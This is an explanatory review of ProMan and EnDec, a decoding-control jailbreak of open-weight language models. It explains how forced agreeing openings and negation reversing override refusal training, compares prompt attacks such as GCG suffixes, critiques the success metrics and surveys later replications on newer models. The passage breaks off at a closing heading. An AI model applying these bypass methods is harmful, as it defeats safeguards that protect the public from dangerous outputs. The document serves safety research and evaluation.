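# ProMan: how control of decoding defeats the safety training of open-weight language models

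## What is ProMan, and how does it work?

ProMan, short for Probability Manipulation, is a method for making a language model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. It works on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The person running the model leaves those parameters unchanged and interferes only with the choice of the next word. Zhang, Guo and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University introduced the method in October 2023 in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*. They concluded that safety training does not prevent people from misusing such models. In 2024 they presented a revised version, called EnDec (Enforced Decoding), at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

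The ProMan paper tests "alignment" in the narrow sense of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A plainer name for this is "safety training."

### How a model picks its words

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands of entries. A function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If z[i] is the logit of token i, its probability is

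p(i) = exp(z[i]) / Σⱼ exp(z[j])

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. Decoding is the procedure that then picks a token. It may take the likeliest one, or draw at random, often from a shortlist of the likeliest. The program appends the pick to the text, and the model computes fresh logits for the next position from the lengthened text. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 such rounds. Nothing in the text marks which tokens came out of the model's own probabilities and which came from somewhere else, and every later token depends on all of them alike.

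Safety training shifts these probabilities. A model first learns from an enormous body of online text, which unavoidably includes harmful material. Developers then adjust it through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or both. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on example answers written by people or by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. After either kind of training, a refusal can be by far the most likely reply to a harmful request. But the training doesn't necessarily erase what the model learned earlier about the harmful subject, and a word of agreement that has become very unlikely still has a probability above zero.

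### What the attacker has and lacks

Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about who attacks and with what means, called the threat model, are easy to meet. The attacker downloads a model from a sharing site such as Hugging Face and has enough computing power to run it, which anyone can rent from a cloud provider. The attacker wants the model to answer every request, including those for criminal instructions, biased text or private data. The attacker also knows nothing about the subject, so someone who wants a computer virus, for example, does not know how to write one.

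That last assumption shapes the whole method. An attacker who controls decoding could dictate every token of the answer, but, as the authors point out, would then be writing the malicious answer alone. The attack is useful only if forcing a few words that require no expertise leads the model to supply the rest.

A company that hosts a model on its own computers has defences beyond the model's refusals. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check for requests in guarded areas of biology and for harmful outputs. When a classifier flags either, the service passes the request to a less capable model. Users cannot switch off the classifiers because they don't control the company's computers.

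Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think filters are well worth releasing alongside an open-weight model, but say they are trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which covers the company's open-weight models, warns that developers may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's hosted services, and that the company cannot revoke access after release. As Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) observe in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, this leaves refusals trained into the model as the main defence.

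In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) add that filters on prompts also fail here because the manipulation happens after the model has taken in the prompt. This is right about filters that look for suspicious wording, since a ProMan prompt contains none. A filter that recognises harmful requests could easily catch the attacker's plainly worded request, and it fails only because the attacker doesn't have to run the filter.

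### Probability manipulation

The basic step fits in one line:

z′ = z + δ · mₜ

Here z is the list of logits at the current position, one for each token in the vocabulary, and t is the token the attacker wants. The mask mₜ is a list of the same length with a 1 in the entry for t and a 0 everywhere else. The number δ is positive, and z′ is the list that goes into softmax instead of z. So the attacker adds δ to t's logit and leaves the others unchanged. Since probabilities must add up to one, this raises the probability of t and lowers those of the other tokens by the same total amount.

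If a model had a vocabulary of only three tokens, its logits after a harmful request might be 5 for "Sorry", 1 for "Sure" and 0 for a third token that stands for everything else. The exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so softmax gives "Sorry" 97.6%, "Sure" 1.8% and the third token 0.7%. The model will almost certainly begin with an apology. Adding 10 to the logit of "Sure" raises its exponential to about 59,900 and its probability to about 99.8%. In general, adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by exp(δ), which is roughly 22,000 for δ = 10.

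The 10 suits only this toy case. In a real model, the preferred token can lead the wanted one by a wider margin, and thousands of other tokens also compete. When Zhang and colleagues varied δ, small values often failed to force the wanted token. Past a certain size, the exact value made no difference because the wanted token came out every time, so adding δ had the same effect as typing the word in by hand.

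### Agreeing first, then never disagreeing

ProMan applies the step in two places. At the start of the answer, it forces an affirmative prefix, a few agreeing words such as "Sure, here is", one token at a time. It then stops forcing tokens, and the model's next logits depend on a text in which the answer has already begun to comply with the request, so a refusal fits poorly.

This is now usually called prefilling. Struppek and colleagues describe it as a change in what the model conditions on. Normally the first token y₁ comes from the distribution P(y₁ | x), where x is the request. If the attacker fixes the first k tokens as ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, the request and the parameters stay the same, but the first token the model generates comes from P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ).

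Zhang and colleagues thought that forcing an agreeable opening was not enough, because the model can still call the request illegal a sentence later and stop. They therefore added negation reversing, which stays active through the whole answer. Whenever the model is about to produce a word from a short list of refusing or disapproving words, ProMan forces the opposite word instead. In the paper's example, a user asks for help building a bomb. ProMan forces the opening "Sure", the model continues with "it is" unaided, and ProMan then forces "legal" where "illegal" would have followed. Zhang and colleagues found that the list needs only a few common words. In their tests, the two parts together drew more harmful answers than either did alone.

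One of their cases shows the combined effect of the reversals. They asked ChatGLM, an open-weight chat model, about getting away with insider trading. Without intervention, it described insider trading as a serious crime. With negation reversing on, replacing two words changed the opening from condemnation to approval, and the model went on to give tips.

The case also exposes a weakness in negation reversing, which works on single words regardless of the sentence's purpose. It reverses "illegal" in a correct statement about the law just as it does in a refusal, so the altered ChatGLM answer stated that insider trading is legal in many countries. The authors assume an attacker who knows nothing about the subject, and such an attacker would have difficulty noticing these errors.

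### What changed in EnDec

The ACL version, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding*, keeps the question, the threat model and both uses, but drops δ. The program lets the model pick a token x in the ordinary way and then applies a rule:

x′ = x̃ if cond(x) holds, and x′ = x otherwise

Here x̃ is a replacement that the attacker has set in advance, cond is the condition that triggers it, and x′ is the token that enters the text. For the affirmative prefix, the condition depends only on position, so the first few tokens are always replacements. This has the same effect on the text as a very large δ, but it is simpler because the attacker can swap a token and let the model continue without changing the logits.

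Negation reversing changed more. In the preprint, a word had to be on the list to trigger a reversal. EnDec uses a separate model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with related meanings. If the language model chooses a word whose embedding is close enough to that of a listed negative word, EnDec replaces it with the listed opposite. A list of fewer than ten pairs can therefore catch many words that are not on it. The threshold must be set with some care, because opposites such as "legal" and "illegal" appear in much the same sentences, so their embeddings are often close too.

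Later papers do not always distinguish between the two versions. Rachidy and colleagues class the method as "logit manipulation" and describe EnDec as raising the logits of agreeing tokens, which is how the preprint version worked.

### Other routes to the same opening

Attacks before ProMan also tried to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. The ProMan paper compares its method with two of them from the summer of 2023, both of which work by changing the prompt.

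The simpler method is to tell the model, in the prompt, to begin its answer with a particular harmless-looking phrase. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this prefix injection in *Jailbroken*, which studied attackers who could only type into a chat interface and had no access to the model's weights. They suggested that the model complies because training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions, and an instruction about how to begin looks harmless. Once the phrase is there, they argued, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation in the kind of text the model first learned from. The wording of the phrase matters, because GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers when they replaced it with a bare greeting. They also tried prompts that forbid the usual words of refusal, which is a prompt-based counterpart to negation reversing.

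But a model can ignore an instruction, and Zhang and colleagues recorded cases in which it did. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, had already judged the manual approach "only marginally successful", and replaced asking with a search. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, appends a string of tokens to the request and keeps altering the string so as to minimise

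L = −log p(agreeing opening | request + string)

which is the same as making the agreeing opening as likely as possible. In each round the method uses the model's gradients, which estimate how much each possible change of a token would help, to draw up a shortlist of single-token replacements. It tests a sample of them and keeps the best. The resulting suffix usually reads as gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues had to search for about twelve hours on two high-end graphics processors to produce one suffix. The gibberish can also interfere with the request. In one of their examples, the suffix happened to contain programming terms, and the model treated these as part of the request and wrote a harmless practice script. ProMan avoids both problems because it inserts the opening directly instead of searching for a prompt that makes it likely.

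Prompt attacks, however, can target more models. A prompt can be sent through any chat window, and Zou and colleagues found that suffixes they had developed on open models also worked against commercial services. ProMan needs control of decoding, so it is useless against a hosted model unless the provider gives users some of that control, as certain commercial interfaces have done by giving access to logits.

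At about the same time, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* that an attacker may not have to force any words. They changed only the ordinary settings of decoding, such as the sampling method. One common setting, the temperature, divides every logit by a fixed number before softmax, and the toy example shows why changing it could matter. At a temperature of 1, "Sure" has a probability of 1.8%. At a temperature of 2, the gaps between the logits halve and the probability rises to about 11%, so someone who draws a handful of answers has a fair chance of getting one that starts by agreeing. Across 11 open models, Huang and colleagues raised the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack counts as successful, from 0% to more than 95%. They also proposed safety training that covers many decoding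 strategies instead of one, which reduced the success rate of their attack to a reasonable degree.

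## What did the experiments show, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Zhang and colleagues tested ProMan on four open-weight models, each with six or seven billion parameters. They used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests on topics such as cybercrime, fraud, violence, racism and terrorism, which Zou and colleagues had published with their suffix attack. Two of the models were popular ones, Vicuna-7B, with more than 125,000 downloads, and ChatGLM2-6B, with more than 460,000. The other two, Marcoroni-7B and Llama-2-7B-LoRA-assemble (Llama-2-LoRA from here on), held the top two places for their size on a public leaderboard in October 2023.

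The authors scored the answers in two ways. ASR-A ("affirmative") is the share of answers that contain none of 28 phrases typical of refusals. ASR-H ("harmful") is the share that another language model, the judge, classified as harmful. The judge received each answer without the request.

### Results

The table gives ASR-H for both versions of the method and for two rival attacks. One rival adds a request to the prompt that the model begin with "Sure, here is", and the other adds an optimised GCG suffix. The ACL version of the paper adds results for Mistral-7B, which the authors describe as strongly aligned.

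| Attack | Vicuna | ChatGLM | Marcoroni | Llama-2-LoRA | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the opening | 87.31% | 54.23% | 64.04% | 23.67% | 43.27% |
| Optimised suffix | 76.92% | 20.96% | 49.62% | 40.58% | 12.69% |
| ProMan (2023) | 91.15% | 86.54% | 88.65% | 68.65% | not tested |
| EnDec (2024) | 95.38% | 92.12% | 88.65% | 85.58% | 87.88% |

ProMan's forced decoding scored highest on every model, and it needed none of the roughly twelve hours of computing used to produce the suffix. Its lead over the better rival was 32 points on ChatGLM and 28 on Llama-2-LoRA, but only 4 on Vicuna, where asking for the opening already worked 87% of the time. The paper reports no margins of error, and with 520 requests, chance alone can easily move a rate near 90% by two or three points.

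They also ran each half of ProMan without the other. In the next table, each cell gives ASR-H first and ASR-A second.

| Model (preprint version) | Negation reversing only | Affirmative prefix only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 68.08 / 83.08% | 80.75 / 40.96% | 91.15 / 92.31% |
| ChatGLM | 50.38 / 64.23% | 83.85 / 54.62% | 86.54 / 91.92% |
| Marcoroni | 71.15 / 92.69% | 83.85 / 83.65% | 88.65 / 95.19% |
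| Llama-2-LoRA | 30.38 / 92.31% | 64.23 / 73.08% | 68.65 / 90.00% |

The affirmative prefix accounts for most of the attack's success as measured by ASR-H. Adding negation reversing raised ASR-H by 10 points on Vicuna and by 3 to 5 points on the other models. The authors' claim that the wording of the prefix rarely matters holds for Vicuna and Marcoroni but not for the other two models. Cutting the prefix to the single word "Sure" lowered ASR-H from 86.54% to 55.96% on ChatGLM and from 68.65% to 33.27% on Llama-2-LoRA.

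### Counting refusal words

ASR-A is a poor measure of this attack because negation reversing removes some of the words that ASR-A uses to detect refusals. Four of the six words reversed in the preprint version also occur in phrases on the ASR-A list. On Vicuna, adding negation reversing to the prefix raised ASR-A by 51 points but ASR-H by only 10, so much of the rise in ASR-A reflects the edit itself. The discrepancy is starker on Llama-2-LoRA, where, with negation reversing alone, 92% of answers contained no refusal phrase but the judge found only 30% harmful.

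ASR-A is also unreliable for the optimised suffix. On Marcoroni, the suffix reached an ASR-A of 95.38% but an ASR-H of 49.62%. The harmless practice script that Marcoroni wrote after misreading the suffix would count as a success under ASR-A because it contains no apologies.

Zhang and colleagues point out an error in the opposite direction. If a model gives harmful instructions but adds a disclaimer, ASR-A counts the attack as a failure. This probably explains why asking for the opening scored 87.31% on Vicuna by ASR-H but 28.27% by ASR-A. The error is a good reason to report a second measure, but it doesn't make the first one reliable.

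Later work found that matching refusal words is unreliable in general. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared several automated scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Matching refusal words overrated the answers by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.394 between its ranking and the human one.

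### Asking another model

That leaves ASR-H, whose judge was Marcoroni-7B, one of the four attacked models. In the Marcoroni column, then, the model graded its own answers. The other columns have a less obvious problem, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out in a formula. If α is the true share of harmful answers, the expected success rate is

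E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. In their example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so the measured success rates come out at 46% and 60%.

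The same can happen between attacks, and there is reason to expect it with ProMan because negation reversing can turn a condemnation of a crime into praise. A judge given only the answer may well classify such a paragraph as harmful even if it contains nothing a criminal could use. The 10 points that negation reversing added on Vicuna could come partly from such answers.

Zhang and colleagues checked the judge in two ways. In the ACL version, they read the 24 Vicuna answers, out of 520, that the judge had called safe. Vicuna had agreed to the request in 20 of them. Only 4 contained no harmful information at all, and all 4 came from requests to encourage self-harm or suicide. The authors conclude that the judge was, if anything, too lenient. But their appendix describes the 20 answers as containing nothing overtly harmful, so Vicuna seems to have agreed to these requests without helping with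 them. The authors also don't report reading the 496 answers that the judge had called harmful, which is where any overcounting would be.

In the other check, eight people each compared the three attacks' answers to ten requests and picked the most harmful answer to each. They chose EnDec's in 52 of 80 cases (65%), against 18 for the optimised suffix and 10 for simply asking. If the attacks had been equally good, each would have received about 27 votes, so the result supports EnDec's lead. But the sample is small, and the description suggests that all eight people saw the same ten requests. Picking the worst of three answers also doesn't show that the worst one was dangerous.

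Later research gives more reason for caution. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges built to detect harmful content with 6,642 human labels on answers that models gave under several common attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The study included only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. This excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so accuracy over all answers would be higher. The study did not test forced decoding or Marcoroni, but even its specialised judges performed poorly, and Marcoroni was a general-purpose model given a one-line question.

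### Missing and weak comparisons

Neither version of the paper has a table of how often the models answer AdvBench requests without an attack. The nearest figure comes from the preprint's test of different values of δ. When δ was too small to force the wanted words, Vicuna's ASR-H was 2.69%, or 14 out of 520. The rise from there to 91.15% is far too large to be due to the judge's errors, and is the paper's best evidence that ProMan overrides a working refusal.

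No such figure exists for the other models, and it would matter most for Marcoroni and Llama-2-LoRA. Both are community fine-tunes, existing models that outside developers trained further, and Zhang and colleagues do not document what safety training either had. They show both models refusing to give out an email address, so the models had some tendency to refuse, but how much of it ProMan had to overcome is unknown. Zhang and colleagues did not test Llama-2-Chat, the version that Meta itself trained for safety, though later researchers did.

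A high rate without an attack is quite possible. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study with a different set of 160 requests, in which Vicuna-7B "failed" 52% of the time without an attack. Many of those requests were harmless, such as a question about using adult dating apps. AdvBench's requests are mostly more harmful, but they are less varied than their number suggests. A language model wrote them, and Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 ask for instructions for making a bomb.

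The optimised suffix was also weaker than it could have been. The authors produced one suffix using 25 AdvBench requests and four models (two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco), then used it on every model tested. Of those four, only Vicuna-7B was also among the models tested, and the suffix reached 76.92% on it. On the other tested models, it reached between 12.69% and 49.62%. The authors reasonably take this as a sign that such suffixes transfer badly, but someone with a model's weights can optimise a suffix on that model directly. The results show that ProMan beats a transferred suffix with far less computation, but not how it compares with a suffix optimised for each model.

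The comparison with asking is also uneven, because it sets a two-part attack against a one-part prompt. Forcing the opening without negation reversing is a closer match to asking. On Vicuna, this scored 80.75%, below the 87.31% for asking, but on the other three models it scored 20 to 41 points higher than asking for the same words. So forcing has a large advantage over asking on models that tend to ignore the instruction, which Vicuna apparently doesn't.

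ProMan's rates are also not comparable with the success rate above 95% that Huang and colleagues reported for changing decoding settings. ProMan's rates rest on one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the method of Huang and colleagues generates 392 answers to each request, picks the most promising one and counts a success if it is harmful. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

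### What changed between the versions

ASR-H rose by 4 points on Vicuna, 6 on ChatGLM and 17 on Llama-2-LoRA between the preprint and the ACL version. The published figures don't support attributing this rise to the new, embedding-based form of negation reversing, although that is the natural explanation because both versions force the same opening. All eight figures for negation reversing alone are the same in both versions. The results for Marcoroni are also identical, as are the ASR-A figures for ChatGLM and Llama-2-LoRA.

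The authors probably reran some of the experiments and kept the old results for the rest, but they don't say so. The ACL text still gives the old figure of 86.54% for ChatGLM's ASR-H, while the table gives 92.12%. The mix also weakens the comparison of different openings, because the row for the default opening has new figures and the other rows have old ones.

Another reason to treat the 95.38% on Vicuna as a high estimate is that Zhang and colleagues chose the similarity threshold for replacing words by testing five values on the same model and benchmark. They used the best one for their main results. The other four gave between 76.73% and 91.15%. The preprint's lower figures are safer to quote, since they at least describe a single method.

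### The privacy test

Both versions of the paper also report the same results for an attempt to extract private data. The authors took 50 names from a collection of company emails in the Pile, a large public corpus for training language models. They asked each model for every person's email address and phone number, 100 queries in all, and forced each answer to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is the email address". A third measure, ASR-P, is the share of answers that contain private information. It was 100% for Vicuna, 91% for ChatGLM, 95% for Marcoroni and 88% for Llama-2-LoRA.

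These figures are very weak evidence that the models leaked real personal data, because ASR-P checks only the format of an answer. A program searches the answer for any string shaped like a phone number or an email address. If the answer starts as though it will give an address, the most likely continuation is a string of that shape, whether or not the model has ever seen the real address. A model can invent an email address by joining a person's name to a common mail provider, and the invented address counts as a leak.

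The paper's example suggests that the models made up personal details instead of recalling them from training data. When the authors asked for the same person's email address, the four models gave four different addresses. One of them joined the word "sure", from the forced opening, to the person's first name. To show memorisation, the authors needed to compare each answer with the true address or number in the corpus, and ideally to ask about invented people as well.

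Zhang and colleagues looked for real data among the answers and list eight phone numbers and addresses that also appear on web pages, but a string can appear on the web without belonging to the person in question. The strongest case is a phone number that Marcoroni produced and that they also found in the Pile's email collection. This is consistent with memorisation, although the search result they print doesn't show whose number it is. One traced number supports the claim that models can sometimes reproduce personal data from training, but it doesn't support a leak rate of 88% or more.

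### Is a harmful answer a useful one?

Neither ASR-A nor ASR-H measures whether answers are correct, which matters to an attacker who knows nothing about the subject. For example, ChatGLM's altered answer on insider trading makes a false claim about the law. A judge could easily call that answer harmful, but a person who relied on the claim could go to prison.

This problem affects research on jailbreaks, as attacks on safety training are often called, well beyond ProMan. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found the answers mostly empty or incoherent. Their own scoring method, StrongREJECT, therefore asks for quality as well as compliance:

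score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and a language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. An answer that agrees to help but says nothing useful scores close to zero. Souly and colleagues also applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome. The jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to comply tended to make this model's answers worse.

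A convincing answer can still be wrong, and few researchers can check instructions for a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics or biology, attacked them with eight methods, and checked whether the answers were correct. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

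tax = (accuracy before − accuracy under attack) / accuracy before

Accuracy before the attack is that of the original model, and accuracy under attack counts only questions that the model did not refuse. The tax reached 92% for an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. Fine-tuning the refusals away hardly reduced accuracy, and neither did filling the prompt with many examples of compliant answers. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack succeeds and how much it reduces accuracy, so a high ASR does not mean that the answers are correct. The tax also depends on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6.

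None of these studies tested forced decoding in ProMan's form, so how much it degrades the model's answers is unknown. The affirmative prefix may well do little damage to them, since it leaves the request in plain words and adds only a short opening. Negation reversing is more worrying because it changes the meaning of sentences that later parts of the answer build on. The ACL paper has some evidence of this. When Zhang and colleagues loosened the similarity threshold so that EnDec replaced more words, ASR-H on Vicuna fell to 76.73% while ASR-A stayed at 94.03%. They attribute the fall to the extra replacements making the answers worse.

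## Why do a few forced words undo safety training, and does it still happen?

The usual explanation for attacks like ProMan comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi, Panda and colleagues. They argue that current models have shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of their answers. An attacker who supplies those tokens bypasses most of the training's effect.

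### A product of two probabilities

The probability that a model writes a given answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive parts. If x is a request and h a harmful answer, cut after its first k tokens, then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ … hₖ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁ … hₖ)

Suppose the opening has a probability of 0.001, and the continuation has a probability of 0.6 given the opening. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.0006, or about one in 1,700, so the model will look very safe to anyone who tests it by asking questions. Forcing the opening raises its probability to 1, which raises the probability of the whole answer to 0.6.

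Safety training can make harmful answers as rare as developers like just by making harmful openings rare, and the usual methods do little to stop the model from continuing once it has begun one. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write ones that give the first steps of a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own answers, which almost always open with a refusal once the model has learned to refuse. If harmful openings have a probability of 0.001, 10,000 sampled answers would contain about ten, so the training has few chances to penalise what follows them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces this shallowness to a more general tendency of language models to stay consistent with the text they have already produced.

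### Evidence that the training is shallow

Qi and colleagues compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with the base models from which Meta and Google had made them. A base model has learned from online text but has had no safety training. The researchers fed both versions the same 330 harmful answers and measured, at each position k, how much their predictions for the next token differed:

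D(k) = Σᵥ P_chat(v) · log [P_chat(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities are conditional on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so well into a harmful answer the chat models predicted the next token much as the base models did.

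ProMan also forced base models to begin their answers with refusals. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Other refusing openings were less effective on base Llama, which still gave harmful answers to between 5% and 16% of requests. A base model has evidently learned from ordinary text that an apology is seldom followed by the thing refused, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers just by making the apology likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

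In the test closest to ProMan, researchers forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin its replies with the opening tokens of harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without forced tokens, the model gave almost no harmful answers. It complied in 42.1% of cases after 5 forced tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. This is a stronger intervention than ProMan's generic "Sure, here is", since 40 tokens of a harmful answer may already contain part of the instructions.

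Most of the damage came from the first five forced tokens, as the theory predicts. But the model still avoided a harmful answer in 43% of cases after 40 forced tokens, so "a few tokens deep" is an approximation, and some of the safety training reached further into the answer.

The theory also accounts for optimised suffixes and unusual decoding settings, which both work by raising the first factor.

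More recently, *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) examined models' internal activations during an attack, using a technique that translates them into the vocabulary words they favour. It tracked one signal based on refusing words such as "sorry" and another based on words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both signals weakened as the forced opening grew longer, but only the refusal signal fell to the level usual for harmless requests. The activations therefore still marked the request as harmful after the tendency to refuse had faded. In attacks that failed, the refusal signal recovered more strongly during the rest of the answer. Negation reversing is meant to prevent this kind of recovery.

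### Early replication

In December 2023, two months after the ProMan preprint, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues reported a similar effect in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*. They used 485 of the AdvBench requests and included Llama-2-7B-Chat, which the ProMan experiments had left out. They judged the answers themselves and found that Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.41% of requests without an attack, 35.32% after an agreeing opening that named the request, and 90.89% after a longer opening tailored to the request. According to an automated judge, Vicuna-7B's compliance rose from 6.39% to about 85% with either kind of opening.

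The difference between the two models suggests that Meta's safety training gave some protection against a simple forced agreement such as "Sure, here is". It also suggests that those words alone would have worked less often on a more carefully trained model of the time than ProMan's high rates on Vicuna and the community fine-tunes imply.

The automated judge gave the longer openings a success rate of 66.19% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, well below the human figure. Vega and colleagues think the judge gave too much weight to phrases such as "I'm sorry" in answers that were otherwise harmful. However, a single author did the human scoring, and counted any answer with substantial harmful content as a success, even if the model later refused to continue. Vega and colleagues also noticed that successful answers were often vague and sometimes wrong.

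### Fifty models and 23 kinds of opening

Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI ran the largest test in February 2026. They tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models, using 179 requests that mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they tried five variants of each kind and counted the kind as successful if any variant worked. A variant worked if two judge models both rated the answer harmful and one of them also found that it gave substantial help.

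For most of the recent large models, the best single kind of opening succeeded on anywhere from 74% of requests (GLM-4.7) to over 90% (Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct). Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one Qwen family they were more vulnerable.

The study also reports success rates close to 100%, but these allow an attacker up to 115 tries per request, covering all 23 kinds in all five variants. For comparison, the researchers also sent every request 115 times without forcing any words. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next still refused most requests, so forcing words made a real difference for those two. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, and most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also did badly. For those models, the near-100% rates reflect weak safety training and repeated tries more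 than the effect of forced words.

ProMan's kind of opening, a generic agreement, succeeded on an average of only 19.6% of requests across six recent models, even with five tries, compared with 47.1% when the agreement named the request. In the ProMan preprint, a generic opening without negation reversing had scored between 64% and 84% with one try. Safety training has probably improved, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much, because the newer test used more dangerous requests and stricter judges. No one seems to have repeated the full ProMan method, with negation reversing, on these models.

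Reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer, showed partial resistance. The best general-purpose opening succeeded on only about 32% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Forcing words at the start of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning succeeded on 25% of requests across all tries. But attacks tailored to the two models raised these figures to 83.8% and 92.2%. Several other reasoning models produced the harmful content in their reasoning, then refused in the final answer. ProMan counts these cases as successful attacks, which is fair for open-weight models because whoever runs one can also read its reasoning.

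Struppek and colleagues also compared forced openings with models whose weights other people had edited to remove refusals. The edited models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 98% of requests, about as often as forced openings did when given all their allowed attempts. The two methods differed more in the quality and detail of their answers. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, preferred the answers obtained by forcing in 86.9% of comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B, but preferred those of the edited models in 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

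The same study has some evidence on whether forced openings make answers less accurate. On 500 mathematics problems, most openings reduced the Qwen3-Next models' accuracy little or not at all. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 96.2% by between 10 and 54 percentage points under almost all of them, because it had to answer without its usual reasoning. The attack tailored to it reduced accuracy by only 4.8 points. Struppek and colleagues expect most of the harmful answers to be largely correct, but they did not check them and relied entirely on automated judges.

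### Models released in 2026

Two later studies tested open-weight models from 2026. Yang and colleagues included Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model released in April. Both studies used 100 AdvBench requests and tried each one once. The table compares their results with those for older models.

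| Model | Tested by | No forced opening | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vega and colleagues | 0.41% | 35.32% (naming the request) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yang and colleagues | 6% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Yang and colleagues | 1% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yang and colleagues | 1% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Brůna and colleagues | 0% | 19% (generic), 56% (naming the request) |

The studies used different judges, so small differences between their results mean little. But within the study by Yang and colleagues, the two new models refused more reliably than Llama-3.1-8B without forcing and complied more often when forced. On two other sets of requests, forcing succeeded 80.5% and 82.7% of the time for Gemma and 64.2% and 77.3% for Qwen. Shallow training would produce this pattern, with a very small first factor and a large second one. Both models are small, and the researchers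 had switched off Qwen's reasoning.

DeepSeek V4 Flash held up better against generic agreement. In a further 22% of cases it began to comply and then stopped, possibly because its reasoning helped it recover. A stronger attack raised full compliance to 76%. DeepSeek V4 Flash was also the judge in this study, but its ratings matched a researcher's in 92 of 100 rescored cases. Neither study covers the largest open-weight models released late in 2026.

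Brůna and colleagues also found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, never exceeded 1%, which they take as a sign that developers can fix the problem. The result is encouraging, but they tested the model through Anthropic's service, so we can't tell how much of it is due to the model's training and how much to any other protection the service applies. Several providers have also stopped letting users supply the start of an answer, but this doesn't protect models that people run themselves.

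### Repairs stored in the weights

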